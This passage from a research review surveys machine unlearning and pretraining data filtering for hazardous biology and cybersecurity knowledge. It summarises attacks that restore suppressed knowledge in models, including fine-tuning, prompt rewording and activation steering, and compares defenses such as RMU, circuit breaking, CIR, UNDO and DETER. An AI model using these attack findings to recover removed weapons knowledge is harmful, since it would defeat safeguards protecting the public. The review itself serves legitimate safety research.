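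In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker access to the weights. They tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released and two versions of Zephyr that they had trained themselves, one with NPO, the variant of gradient ascent, and the other with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics.

| Accuracy on WMDP biology, percent (Łucki and colleagues) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
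|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Prompt search adapted to unlearning | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Brief fine-tuning | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Changing activations as the model runs | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

The untreated model scored 64.4 percent, so two of the attacks restored nearly everything RMU had suppressed. A small amount of fine-tuning on text unrelated to the questions also brought back most of the knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights. RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, the safeguard that unlearning was supposed to improve on. NPO was the most resistant of the three, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points.

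RMU does better against someone who can only write prompts. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the biology questions, reworded in several ways. They recovered little from RMU, but one kind of rewording raised accuracy to 57.3 percent for ELM, which trains a model to answer as a novice would. Only 40 percent of the RMU model's replies were valid multiple-choice answers, and about 40 percent of those were correct, so part of its low score came from broken output.

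Later methods have not held up much better in models with public weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ran relearning attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 8B treated with nine methods, several of them designed to resist fine-tuning. At a typical learning rate, all nine versions returned to between 61 and 64 percent accuracy on the biology questions, on average within 70 training steps. At the lowest rate tested, the version treated with one method, TAR, was still at 31 percent after 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a higher rate.

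Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on a broad class of defenses that slow later training, including their own. An attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and the resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods are meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning hazardous knowledge. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. Each model's training covered 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in a final phase that had more scientific and instructional text.

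The filter has two stages, a keyword list and a small classifier. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the keywords from the 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two keywords. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labeled examples.

The stricter version, which used only the list, removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in the final one. The milder version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the amount of training equal.

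For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which other researchers had found to be the most tamper-resistant method for finished models. It trains a small set of added weights to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and to make them orthogonal to the original ones on hazardous text, which is meant to scramble the model's processing of that text. A variant also trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations that are designed to bring out the unwanted answers.

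Filtering and circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge about equally well when the model had not been tampered with. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the model could not see the answer choices. Filtering did not measurably harm performance on MMLU subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

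The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers for two passes (10,000 steps and 305 million tokens). The filtered models resisted the whole attack, while earlier defenses had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were also the most resistant in every other tampering test except a direct attack on activations, with answers scored by multiple choice. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

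These are the best results for any defense tested at this length, but the test somewhat favored filtering. The filter's key terms came from papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions, so it targeted the same material the benchmark covers. A developer worried about real weapons would have to guess more of what to exclude. The models were also fairly weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the biology questions.

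They don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle either, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get. WMDP was already expensive to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably require more expertise. But nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need.

### Information in the prompt

A model that never learned a piece of information can still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with how the model processes the subject as well as what it remembers. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned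 the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If a search engine can find it, the attacker could read it without the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues even see an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive research only when the user is trusted.

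The researchers expected that teaching the models falsehoods would strengthen the filter further. They had Claude rewrite the forget-set papers in two ways, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, while the other changed the text radically and kept returning to high-school cell biology. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real material under attack, but they showed no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

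The result surprised O'Brien and colleagues, because false papers should not teach correct answers. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better on multiple-choice questions. The errors also probably did not form a consistent false account, because Claude rewrote each paper separately.

Filtering may also work this well only for knowledge. Filtering out toxic text has not given models the same protection, perhaps because a model needs no precise facts to be abusive.

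### Guessing from the answer choices

The suspicion about guessing was reasonable, because a model can score well above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent accuracy on them.

The researchers made two stricter versions of the biology set. For the first, they gave three other language models only the answer choices, without the questions, and discarded every item on which the models could pick the correct answer. This left 868 of the 1,273 questions. In the second version, the tested model gets the question with one answer at a time, and the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrected for length. They removed questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

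Because of this flaw, when earlier results show a treated model rising from 25 to 45 percent after an attack, the model might have recovered some knowledge, or only its ability to notice which answer is longest. The recoveries to more than 60 percent that Łucki and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues report are too large for answer length alone to explain. The flaw may also explain the one test in which filtering did not perform best. The attack on activations worked on multiple-choice questions but not when the choices were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues think it may have improved the models' guessing.

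Even the stricter tests measure only whether a model recognizes a correct answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions, and seldom open-ended ones, to judge whether a capability has been removed.

### Safe questions next to the target

MMLU is also a weak test of whether a model keeps the knowledge it should, because it covers 57 subjects and a model could lose most of its microbiology with hardly any drop in its overall score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) addresses this with WMDP++, which extends WMDP with 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics as close as possible to the hazardous ones. WMDP++ also reports the highest accuracy recovered by any of several prompt-based attacks.

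| Llama 3 8B, biology, percent (Diamant and colleagues) | WMDP, asked directly | WMDP, best attack | MMLU | Safe questions near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 69.1 | not tested | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

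The five methods look similar when judged by direct questions alone. Under attack, their scores range from 28.1 to 62.5 percent. RMU held up best, but the model it was applied to lost 20 points on MMLU and did no better than guessing on the safe biology questions. RMU may have withstood the attacks because it had disabled the model's knowledge of the whole field.

The RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released shows the problem with MMLU more clearly. It scored only 1 point lower than the untreated model overall and 3 points lower on high-school and college biology, but its score on the safe questions near the target fell from 98 to 47 percent.

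Some of this lost knowledge had also been suppressed rather than erased. When Diamant and colleagues gave the ELM version of Zephyr a few sample questions with answers first, its accuracy on the safe biology questions rose from 28 to 93 percent. In other cases, the samples made no difference or lowered the score to chance.

The new questions also have limits. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but other language models checked the biology set. The questions are meant to require doctoral-level expertise, yet an untreated 8-billion-parameter model answered all 100 biology questions correctly, compared with 69 percent of WMDP's. Either the biology questions are much easier than intended, or their wording gives the answers away.

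The figures in the "best attack" column also depend on how strong the attacks were. Diamant and colleagues ran Łucki and colleagues' prompt search on the same released RMU model and reached 36.4 percent on biology, while Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9 percent. A low figure may therefore mean that the search was weak. In addition, none of the attacks in WMDP++ involves fine-tuning.

### Stronger methods in 2026

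Some recent methods for finished models resist relearning much better than RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation for why the older ones fail. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along most others. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the first kind, which are also the easiest to restore. For a direction in which the activations have variance σ², the share of the change that an attacker reverses after T steps is approximately

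1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where c is a positive constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many steps to restore it to the same extent. The derivation treats training as approximately linear and assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same main directions as the forget set. The proposed method removes the high-variance directions from the calculation, so that unlearning has to work through the others.

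The paper's tests used Llama 3.1 8B and cybersecurity questions from Deeb and Roger's filtered version of WMDP. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 28.7 percent, but a relearning attack raised it to 54.6. With the best combination of techniques, the attack raised accuracy only from 25.9 to 31.6 percent, and the model's MMLU score was 0.4 points below the original. Most of the added resistance came from CIR, an older part of that combination that filters weight updates in a similar way to the new technique. Accuracy after the attack was 37.2 percent with CIR but without the new technique, and 52.0 percent with the new technique but without CIR.

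*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar improvement on biology, using Zephyr. After relearning on 60 examples, a model treated with NPO reached 63 percent accuracy, while a version also trained to resist later fine-tuning reached 36 percent.

However, making a model resist relearning can lower its general performance. *SAUL* (2026) compared several methods, all tuned to score close to chance on WMDP. The one built to withstand relearning scored 41.4 percent on MMLU, while the others scored about 54. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to robustness, and the cybersecurity result above shows that a large loss is not inevitable.

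None of these attacks was comparable in scale to O'Brien and colleagues' 305-million-token attack, so filtering still has the best evidence for withstanding a long attack. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that the effect of filtering out a subject lasted longer when the subject was also actively suppressed during pretraining, though the tests used medical text.

### What developers disclose about filtering

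By 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details about what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the results for 6.9-billion-parameter models apply to these developers' much larger models.

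Developers of specialized biology models have been more specific about what they filter out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans. The public version of ESM3, a model of proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Later fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the filtering's protection the fine-tuning removed.

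Developers who filter training data may not have to give up the removed knowledge entirely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the excluded material. According to the paper, this should be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

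## Do results on harmless subjects carry over to hazardous ones?

Models learn harmless subjects such as Korean, multiplication, medicine and the Harry Potter books during pretraining, just as they learn about pathogens, so these subjects have more in common with hazardous knowledge than invented birthdays do. Researchers also use them because models small enough to train from scratch many times are too weak to give meaningful results on WMDP, and experiments that change pretraining itself therefore need an easier subject. As a result, few studies test one method on both harmless and hazardous subjects.

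### One method on Korean, arithmetic and WMDP

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested one method on both harmless and hazardous subjects. It relies on distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

For the harmless tests, the researchers pretrained their own small models. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four arithmetic operations, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For each task, they also trained an ideal model on data without the unwanted material.

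They first tested whether a model that behaves like the ideal model has lost its knowledge of the subject. They trained two students, the full model and a randomly initialized network, to match the ideal model's outputs on both wanted and unwanted text until almost no difference remained. They then fine-tuned both students and the ideal model on the unwanted material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the attacker's best result. The student that began as a random network relearned about as slowly as the ideal model, while the student that began as the full model relearned much faster. Their outputs had been nearly identical before fine-tuning, so a test of outputs alone could not have distinguished them.

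A developer normally has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead used models unlearned with ordinary methods: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on forget-set text. When they distilled these models into randomly initialized networks, the students relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the ideal model. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show that ability.

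The quality of the teacher seems to matter. The untreated arithmetic model solved about 87 percent of both kinds of problem. After maximum entropy, it solved 80 percent of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3 percent of multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it solved 62 percent and 6.8 percent, and distillation helped less than it did after maximum entropy.

Training a random network costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the weights of the unlearned model and then repairs the model by distillation:

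θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, β sets its scale, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 replaces it with a new random network. Raising α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of the ideal model with 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

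Results differed even between the two harmless subjects. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but arithmetic needed about 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. On both subjects, UNDO with α at 0.6 gave a clearly better combination of resistance to relearning and retained ability than the competing methods, including two designed to withstand relearning.

For the WMDP test, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B. UNDO again slowed relearning on both biology and cybersecurity questions, whether the teacher was trained with maximum entropy or RMU. But the model scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU on average, and UNDO no longer had a clear lead, since other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. The harmless tests correctly predicted that distillation would help, but not how it would compare with the alternatives, which developers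 need to know when choosing a method.

Lee and colleagues think they used too little data to repair Gemma. Google pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens, while Lee and colleagues distilled on 300 million, or 0.015 percent as many. They used substitute datasets because they did not have the original corpus. At α = 0.6, the Korean model had needed about 35 percent of its pretraining data to recover, and the arithmetic model about 20 percent. Gemma could not recover at that setting. Its MMLU score was originally 55 percent, and after repair it was 49 percent at α = 0.25, 37 percent at 0.35 and 25 percent, which is chance, at 0.6. They therefore had to use 0.25 on WMDP, a setting that had done little for arithmetic.

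The explanation is plausible, but the share of the corpus may be the wrong measure of how much training a repair needs. For the arithmetic model, 20 percent was only about 20 million tokens, far fewer than Gemma received. It mainly had to recover addition and subtraction, whereas MMLU tests much broader knowledge. The breadth of what the model has to keep may matter more than whether the target is dangerous. The attacks also differed, with one kind of fine-tuning at many learning rates for the small models and seven attack set-ups for the WMDP models. Some rival methods resisted certain attacks but not others.

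The most direct test would be to repeat the WMDP experiment at α = 0.6 with much more distillation data and see whether both the MMLU score and UNDO's lead return. Removing a harmless subject from Gemma with the same 300 million tokens would need less compute. If the lead disappeared there as well, the model or the data budget would probably be why UNDO lost its lead on WMDP. If the lead remained, the cause would more likely be something about the subjects in WMDP.

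### Forget sets written by a language model

Another study, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers both harmless and hazardous subjects and varies the text used for unlearning. Given only a subject's name, GPT-4o-mini writes a textbook on it. The model lists 10 subfields, then topics for four levels of reader from elementary school to PhD, and finally writes 4,000 short chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

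They compared these textbooks with existing forget sets on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using RMU, ELM and circuit breaking. Their combined score is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the target minus half the average percentage drop on three general tests. On biosecurity, the textbook averaged 17.8 over the six combinations of model and method, while the WMDP papers averaged 22.4 and did better in five of the six. On Harry Potter, the textbook averaged 28.1 and excerpts from the novels averaged 15.9.

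The reversal is clearest for Llama treated with RMU. The WMDP papers lowered its accuracy on biosecurity questions from 71.0 to 27.8 percent, while the textbook lowered it only to 49.2. On questions about Harry Potter, the textbook lowered accuracy from 75.6 to 26.2 percent with little effect on a test of school mathematics. The excerpts lowered it only to 36.8 percent and reduced the mathematics score from 75.3 to 20.6.

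Someone who had tested only on Harry Potter would have concluded that the generated textbook is the better forget set, which is wrong for biosecurity. But the existing forget sets are not equivalent. The WMDP papers were a source for the benchmark's questions, whereas the Harry Potter excerpts are ordinary storytelling, much of which contains no facts covered by the questions. The reversal may therefore reflect the quality of the existing forget sets more than the danger of the subject. Four of the six Harry Potter comparisons favor the generated textbook. The other two cannot be checked, because the published table gives identical test scores for both forget sets but different combined scores.

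Results also differed between the two hazardous subjects. On cybersecurity, the WMDP texts scored better in four of the six comparisons, but one very poor result lowered their average to 15.0, below the textbook's 17.3. Leaving out the list of topics when generating the textbook reduced its score on biosecurity from 17.8 to 13.5 but made no difference on cybersecurity. All these scores come from models before any relearning attack, so they measure how well a forget set suppresses a subject, not how long the suppression lasts.

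### Keeping a harmless subject out of pretraining

Experiments on pretraining have mostly used medicine or general biology in place of hazardous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the target is medicine and the neighboring subject to protect is biology. The paper filters individual tokens because a useful document may contain only a few medical phrases, as when an article about growing vegetables in water mentions food poisoning. A small classifier labels each token. Training then skips the loss on medical tokens, and in one version also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

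Across models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering tokens harmed ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. The benefit grew with model size. In the largest model, replacing medical tokens raised the loss on medical text to what an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering brought accuracy on two medical exams close to chance.

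Filtering tokens also made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, models trained without the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but refused ordinary requests no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. If this held for weapons knowledge, a developer could combine token filtering with refusal training, but the paper tested it only on medicine.

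All filters make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the effect of these mistakes with gradient masking. They reserved a small part of the network's weights for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as belonging to that subject changed only the reserved weights, which they set to zero after training. Unlabeled text could change any weight, but once the reserved weights had begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed those weights.

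Masking was first tested on Spanish, in a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Even when the labels missed 40 percent of the Spanish, the rest of the network learned no more from the missed text than an ordinary model would from 2 percent of it. A second test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general ability, masking removed more biology than filtering did, but it made training on general knowledge about 5 percent less efficient.

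The advantage nearly disappeared in the relearning test. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the untreated model's loss, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model trained without biology alone needed 85 million, and one treated with RMU needed 13 million.

Glarou and Jaggi instead use some of the filtered text to train the model against the subject. They rank the documents in a web corpus by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones, which make up 20 percent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. This method, DETER, adds about 2 percent to the training computation. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until its loss on other PubMed text equals that of a model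 trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| PubMed tokens needed, in millions, by model size | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, with almost no increase in loss on general text. The protection is still small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the amount used in pretraining.

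How poorly a model predicts medical text before an attack is a weak indicator of how well it will resist one. DETER normally keeps separate records of past gradients for ordinary training and for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi merged these records in a model with 224 million parameters trained with another optimizer, the increase in medical loss before the attack grew from 8.1 to 25.2, but the model became easier to restore and far worse at biology.

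### Why filtering looks weak in one test and strong in another

The filtered one-billion-parameter model caught up after 0.1 million tokens of PubMed, or two or three training steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. Filtering therefore offered almost no protection on the medical test but was the most durable defense on the biothreat questions.

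Model size is an unlikely explanation. O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat models were about seven times larger, but Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models caught up slightly sooner than their smaller ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that larger models need less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. Unless this trend reverses above 2 billion parameters, the biothreat models should have been easier to restore.

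Medical text that the filter left in the training data doesn't explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to be aggressive, and in their checks it removed 99 percent of medical documents. Removing medical phrases from the remaining documents as well only raised the requirement to 0.23 million tokens. The breadth of the subject may matter more. Medicine overlaps with much ordinary writing about biology and health, so a model trained on that writing has less left to learn than one that lacks a narrow set of facts about pathogens.

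The choice of measure probably accounts for much of the difference. Loss on PubMed is averaged over every token, including many that are ordinary scientific English. The filtered model's loss began only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so it had little to regain. The comparison also favored the attacker, because the unfiltered model received no fine-tuning on PubMed, and the filtered model could match it partly by learning how biomedical papers are written. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate avoids this problem because the untreated model receives the same fine-tuning.

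Glarou and Jaggi's own results on medical questions support this explanation. In the model with 521 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on the correct answers by 1.37. After fine-tuning brought the model's loss on PubMed text to the unfiltered model's level, its loss on the answers was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning had taught it to predict PubMed text without making it any better at medical questions. The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

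DETER's advantage also looks smaller on the questions. At 521 million parameters, the DETER model's loss on medical answers was 5.33 above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 2.32 above it when the PubMed losses matched. By then the attacker had used about 13 times as much text as the filtered model needed, so DETER had still made the answers harder to recover. In a longer attack on the two largest models, DETER still did better than document filtering on the questions, but by the end it was no better than token filtering. The factor of 20 therefore describes how quickly the models learned to predict biomedical papers, and may not apply to medical knowledge.

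However, filtering can look strong even when measured by loss. In the study by Shilov and colleagues, filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens to catch up, more than half of the about 137 million tokens of biology in the whole corpus. One likely reason is that the attack and the test both used Wikipedia, the source of the pretraining data. The models already knew how its articles are written, so they had to learn biology to catch up. Shilov and colleagues also found that the higher loss was spread across many biology tokens and did not come from a few very improbable words.

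Their attack used about 260,000 tokens of biology in each step, more than Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed in total, so the token counts are not directly comparable. But the number of steps differs just as sharply, at more than 300 compared with two or three.

The biothreat attack's length looks less unusual as a share of pretraining data. Its 305 million tokens were about 0.06 percent of those models' data, while Glarou and Jaggi's longer attack reached 0.08 percent. To separate the effect of the measure from that of the subject, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same models. They could record the loss on unseen biothreat papers while attacking O'Brien and colleagues' models, and test accuracy on medical questions while attacking a filtered model large enough to answer them. If the biothreat models quickly matched the unfiltered model's loss but still failed the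 biothreat questions, the two conclusions about filtering would no longer conflict.

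## Does entanglement with general capability explain the differences?

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up on medical text within a few training steps, perhaps because medicine overlaps with so much ordinary writing. A similar overlap might explain why knowledge about pathogens came back after unlearning while most invented birthdays did not. According to this hypothesis, meaningful content depends on the same internal representations as useful abilities, so trying to remove it either damages some of those abilities or leaves the content recoverable.

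The hypothesis is that dangerous knowledge is more entangled with general capability than arbitrary targets are, and that this entanglement makes it hard to remove. The causal claim has two versions. In the trade-off version, a method could remove the content but has to be limited to protect other abilities. In the repair version, the method mostly breaks representations that harmful and harmless content share, and the attacker's fine-tuning then restores them. The trade-off version predicts that a method that doesn't have to protect other abilities would remove the content thoroughly, while the repair version predicts that an attacker could still reverse the removal.

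### What researchers measure

Researchers have measured entanglement in at least three ways. Some measure how much information the forget set and the retain set share. Others check whether forgetting one fact changes the network's weights in the same way as forgetting another. A third group measures how closely the forgotten facts are linked to one another. This third measure differs from entanglement as defined so far because it doesn't involve anything the model should keep.

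A target can score high on one measure of entanglement and low on another. Invented birthdays, for example, share no facts with the retain set, but the sentences that state them look just like sentences about real people's birthdays.

### Facts that appear in both sets

DUSK (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is an unlearning benchmark built from documents with overlapping content. It spreads profiles of 120 fictional professors over five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 who appear nowhere else. The task is to forget one document, and an ideal method would remove its 12 unique professors and keep the 60 that the other documents also describe.

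They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and tried nine versions of existing methods. The scores below measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, except in the last column, which averages six tests of general ability.

| Score out of 100 (Jeung and colleagues) | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other documents | General ability |
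|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Never trained on the forgotten document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Some of this damage was by design, because Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the score for facts found only in the other documents fell below 70. Comparing those facts with the shared ones is more informative. Relative to the model that never saw the forgotten document, the shared facts lost a larger proportion of their score than the others under eight of the nine methods, and about the same proportion under RMU. This happened even though the model had read the shared facts in five styles, which should have made them harder to lose.

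All the professors in DUSK are invented, and the model learned about them in the same fine-tuning run, so neither factor can explain the difference. But the forgotten document states the shared facts, so every method trained directly against them. This resembles using whole biology papers as a forget set, since much of the text in such papers is harmless. The result does not show that a dangerous fact and a different, harmless fact share representations.

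General ability hardly changed, with scores between 35.8 and 40.3 across the nine methods. The loss was mainly in knowledge close to the target, as with the safe biology questions that Diamant and colleagues wrote. DUSK has no relearning test, so it supports only the part of the hypothesis about lost abilities.

### Shared representations inside the network

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* argues for the repair version. A method that makes "Paris" a less likely ending for "The capital of France is" could weaken the model's link between France and Paris, but it could also weaken its grasp of what "capital" means or its expectation that an answer follows "is". To see how much of the change is general, the paper compares the weight updates that would unlearn different facts. Unlearning France's capital also unlearned the fact that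 Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84 percent as strongly. More distant facts, such as which element diamond contains, were affected about 8 percent as strongly.

More surprisingly, unlearning the English sentence about Paris affected a different fact in a similar English sentence more than it affected the same fact in other languages. The effect on the same fact was 54 percent as strong in German as in English, 16 percent in Russian and 4 percent in Portuguese. False statements of the same form were not affected, so the effect does not depend on wording alone. Still, by this measure a harmless fact could easily be as entangled as a dangerous one.

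If an unlearning update mostly changes general representations, an attacker doesn't need the forgotten facts to reverse it. Training on any text that uses the same representations can repair them and make the facts accessible again. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts by training on unrelated ones from the same field.

CIR is meant to prevent this by making unlearning more selective. Before each change to the weights, it discards the components that many of the forget texts share, so that the change mainly affects what is particular to each fact. In the main test, the researchers limited CIR to a 0.1 percent increase in loss on Wikipedia text. Under the same limit, gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by at most 1 percentage point, so the researchers raised the limit for those two methods to 3 percent.

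The researchers then tested the treated versions of Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's relearning attack. After the attack, the reduction in accuracy from CIR was about 80 times that from the best competing method on biology and about 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are large because the other methods had almost no lasting effect. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the best competing method's reduction on biology was about 1 point at most.

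A smaller comparison on the cybersecurity questions, with the same limit on disruption and changes to the same layers, is easier to interpret. Accuracy after the attack was 57.2 percent with circuit breaking alone. Adding CIR lowered it to 43.7 percent, and then replacing the circuit-breaking loss with a more targeted one lowered it to 37.4 percent. About two thirds of the improvement came from CIR.

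The experiment is good evidence that selective changes last longer, but weaker evidence that overlap with useful abilities is the reason, because CIR worked best when it found common components in the forget texts themselves. CIR removes what the hazardous facts share with one another, on the assumption that harmless text shares it too. The mathematical account in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* predicts the same success for a simpler reason, which is that fine-tuning first restores the directions with the most variation, whether or not any useful ability depends on them.

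The wording of the forget set also matters. For *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR), GPT-4.1 wrote short sentences that stated each fact with as little extra text as possible, which greatly reduced the disruption. Some of the entanglement that researchers attribute to a subject may therefore come from the surrounding text in their forget sets. CIR targets only a few hundred facts from WMDP, and real protection would probably require removing far more, according to the paper. It also doesn't test arbitrary facts, so it cannot show that hazardous ones are more entangled.

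### Links among the forgotten facts

One might expect well-connected facts to be the hardest to forget. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that this depends on the method. They studied the Harry Potter novels and US senators from 2000 to 2010, and drew a network for each subject that links people, places and other entities mentioned together in the source text. They then scored each question by the entities it names:

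score = sum over named entities of (number of mentions) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central figure)

For example, a question scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72, if it names a central character and a minor character two links away, once each. Naming another character one link away would add 0.85. The score therefore depends on both the question's wording and the fact it asks about.

The experiment tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on 1,200 questions per subject. Before unlearning, the models answered better-connected questions correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After a method called WHP, which trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After the other method, which combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained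 text, the models answered better-connected questions correctly somewhat less often, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25 for every model on both subjects.

Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP suppresses the answers but leaves the underlying associations intact, while gradient ascent damages the associations. Connected facts share weights, so each gradient ascent step against one fact also damages the others. The contrast holds for both the fictional and the real subject, which models learn about in pretraining. This suggests that whether a fact's connections make it easier or harder to forget depends on the method.

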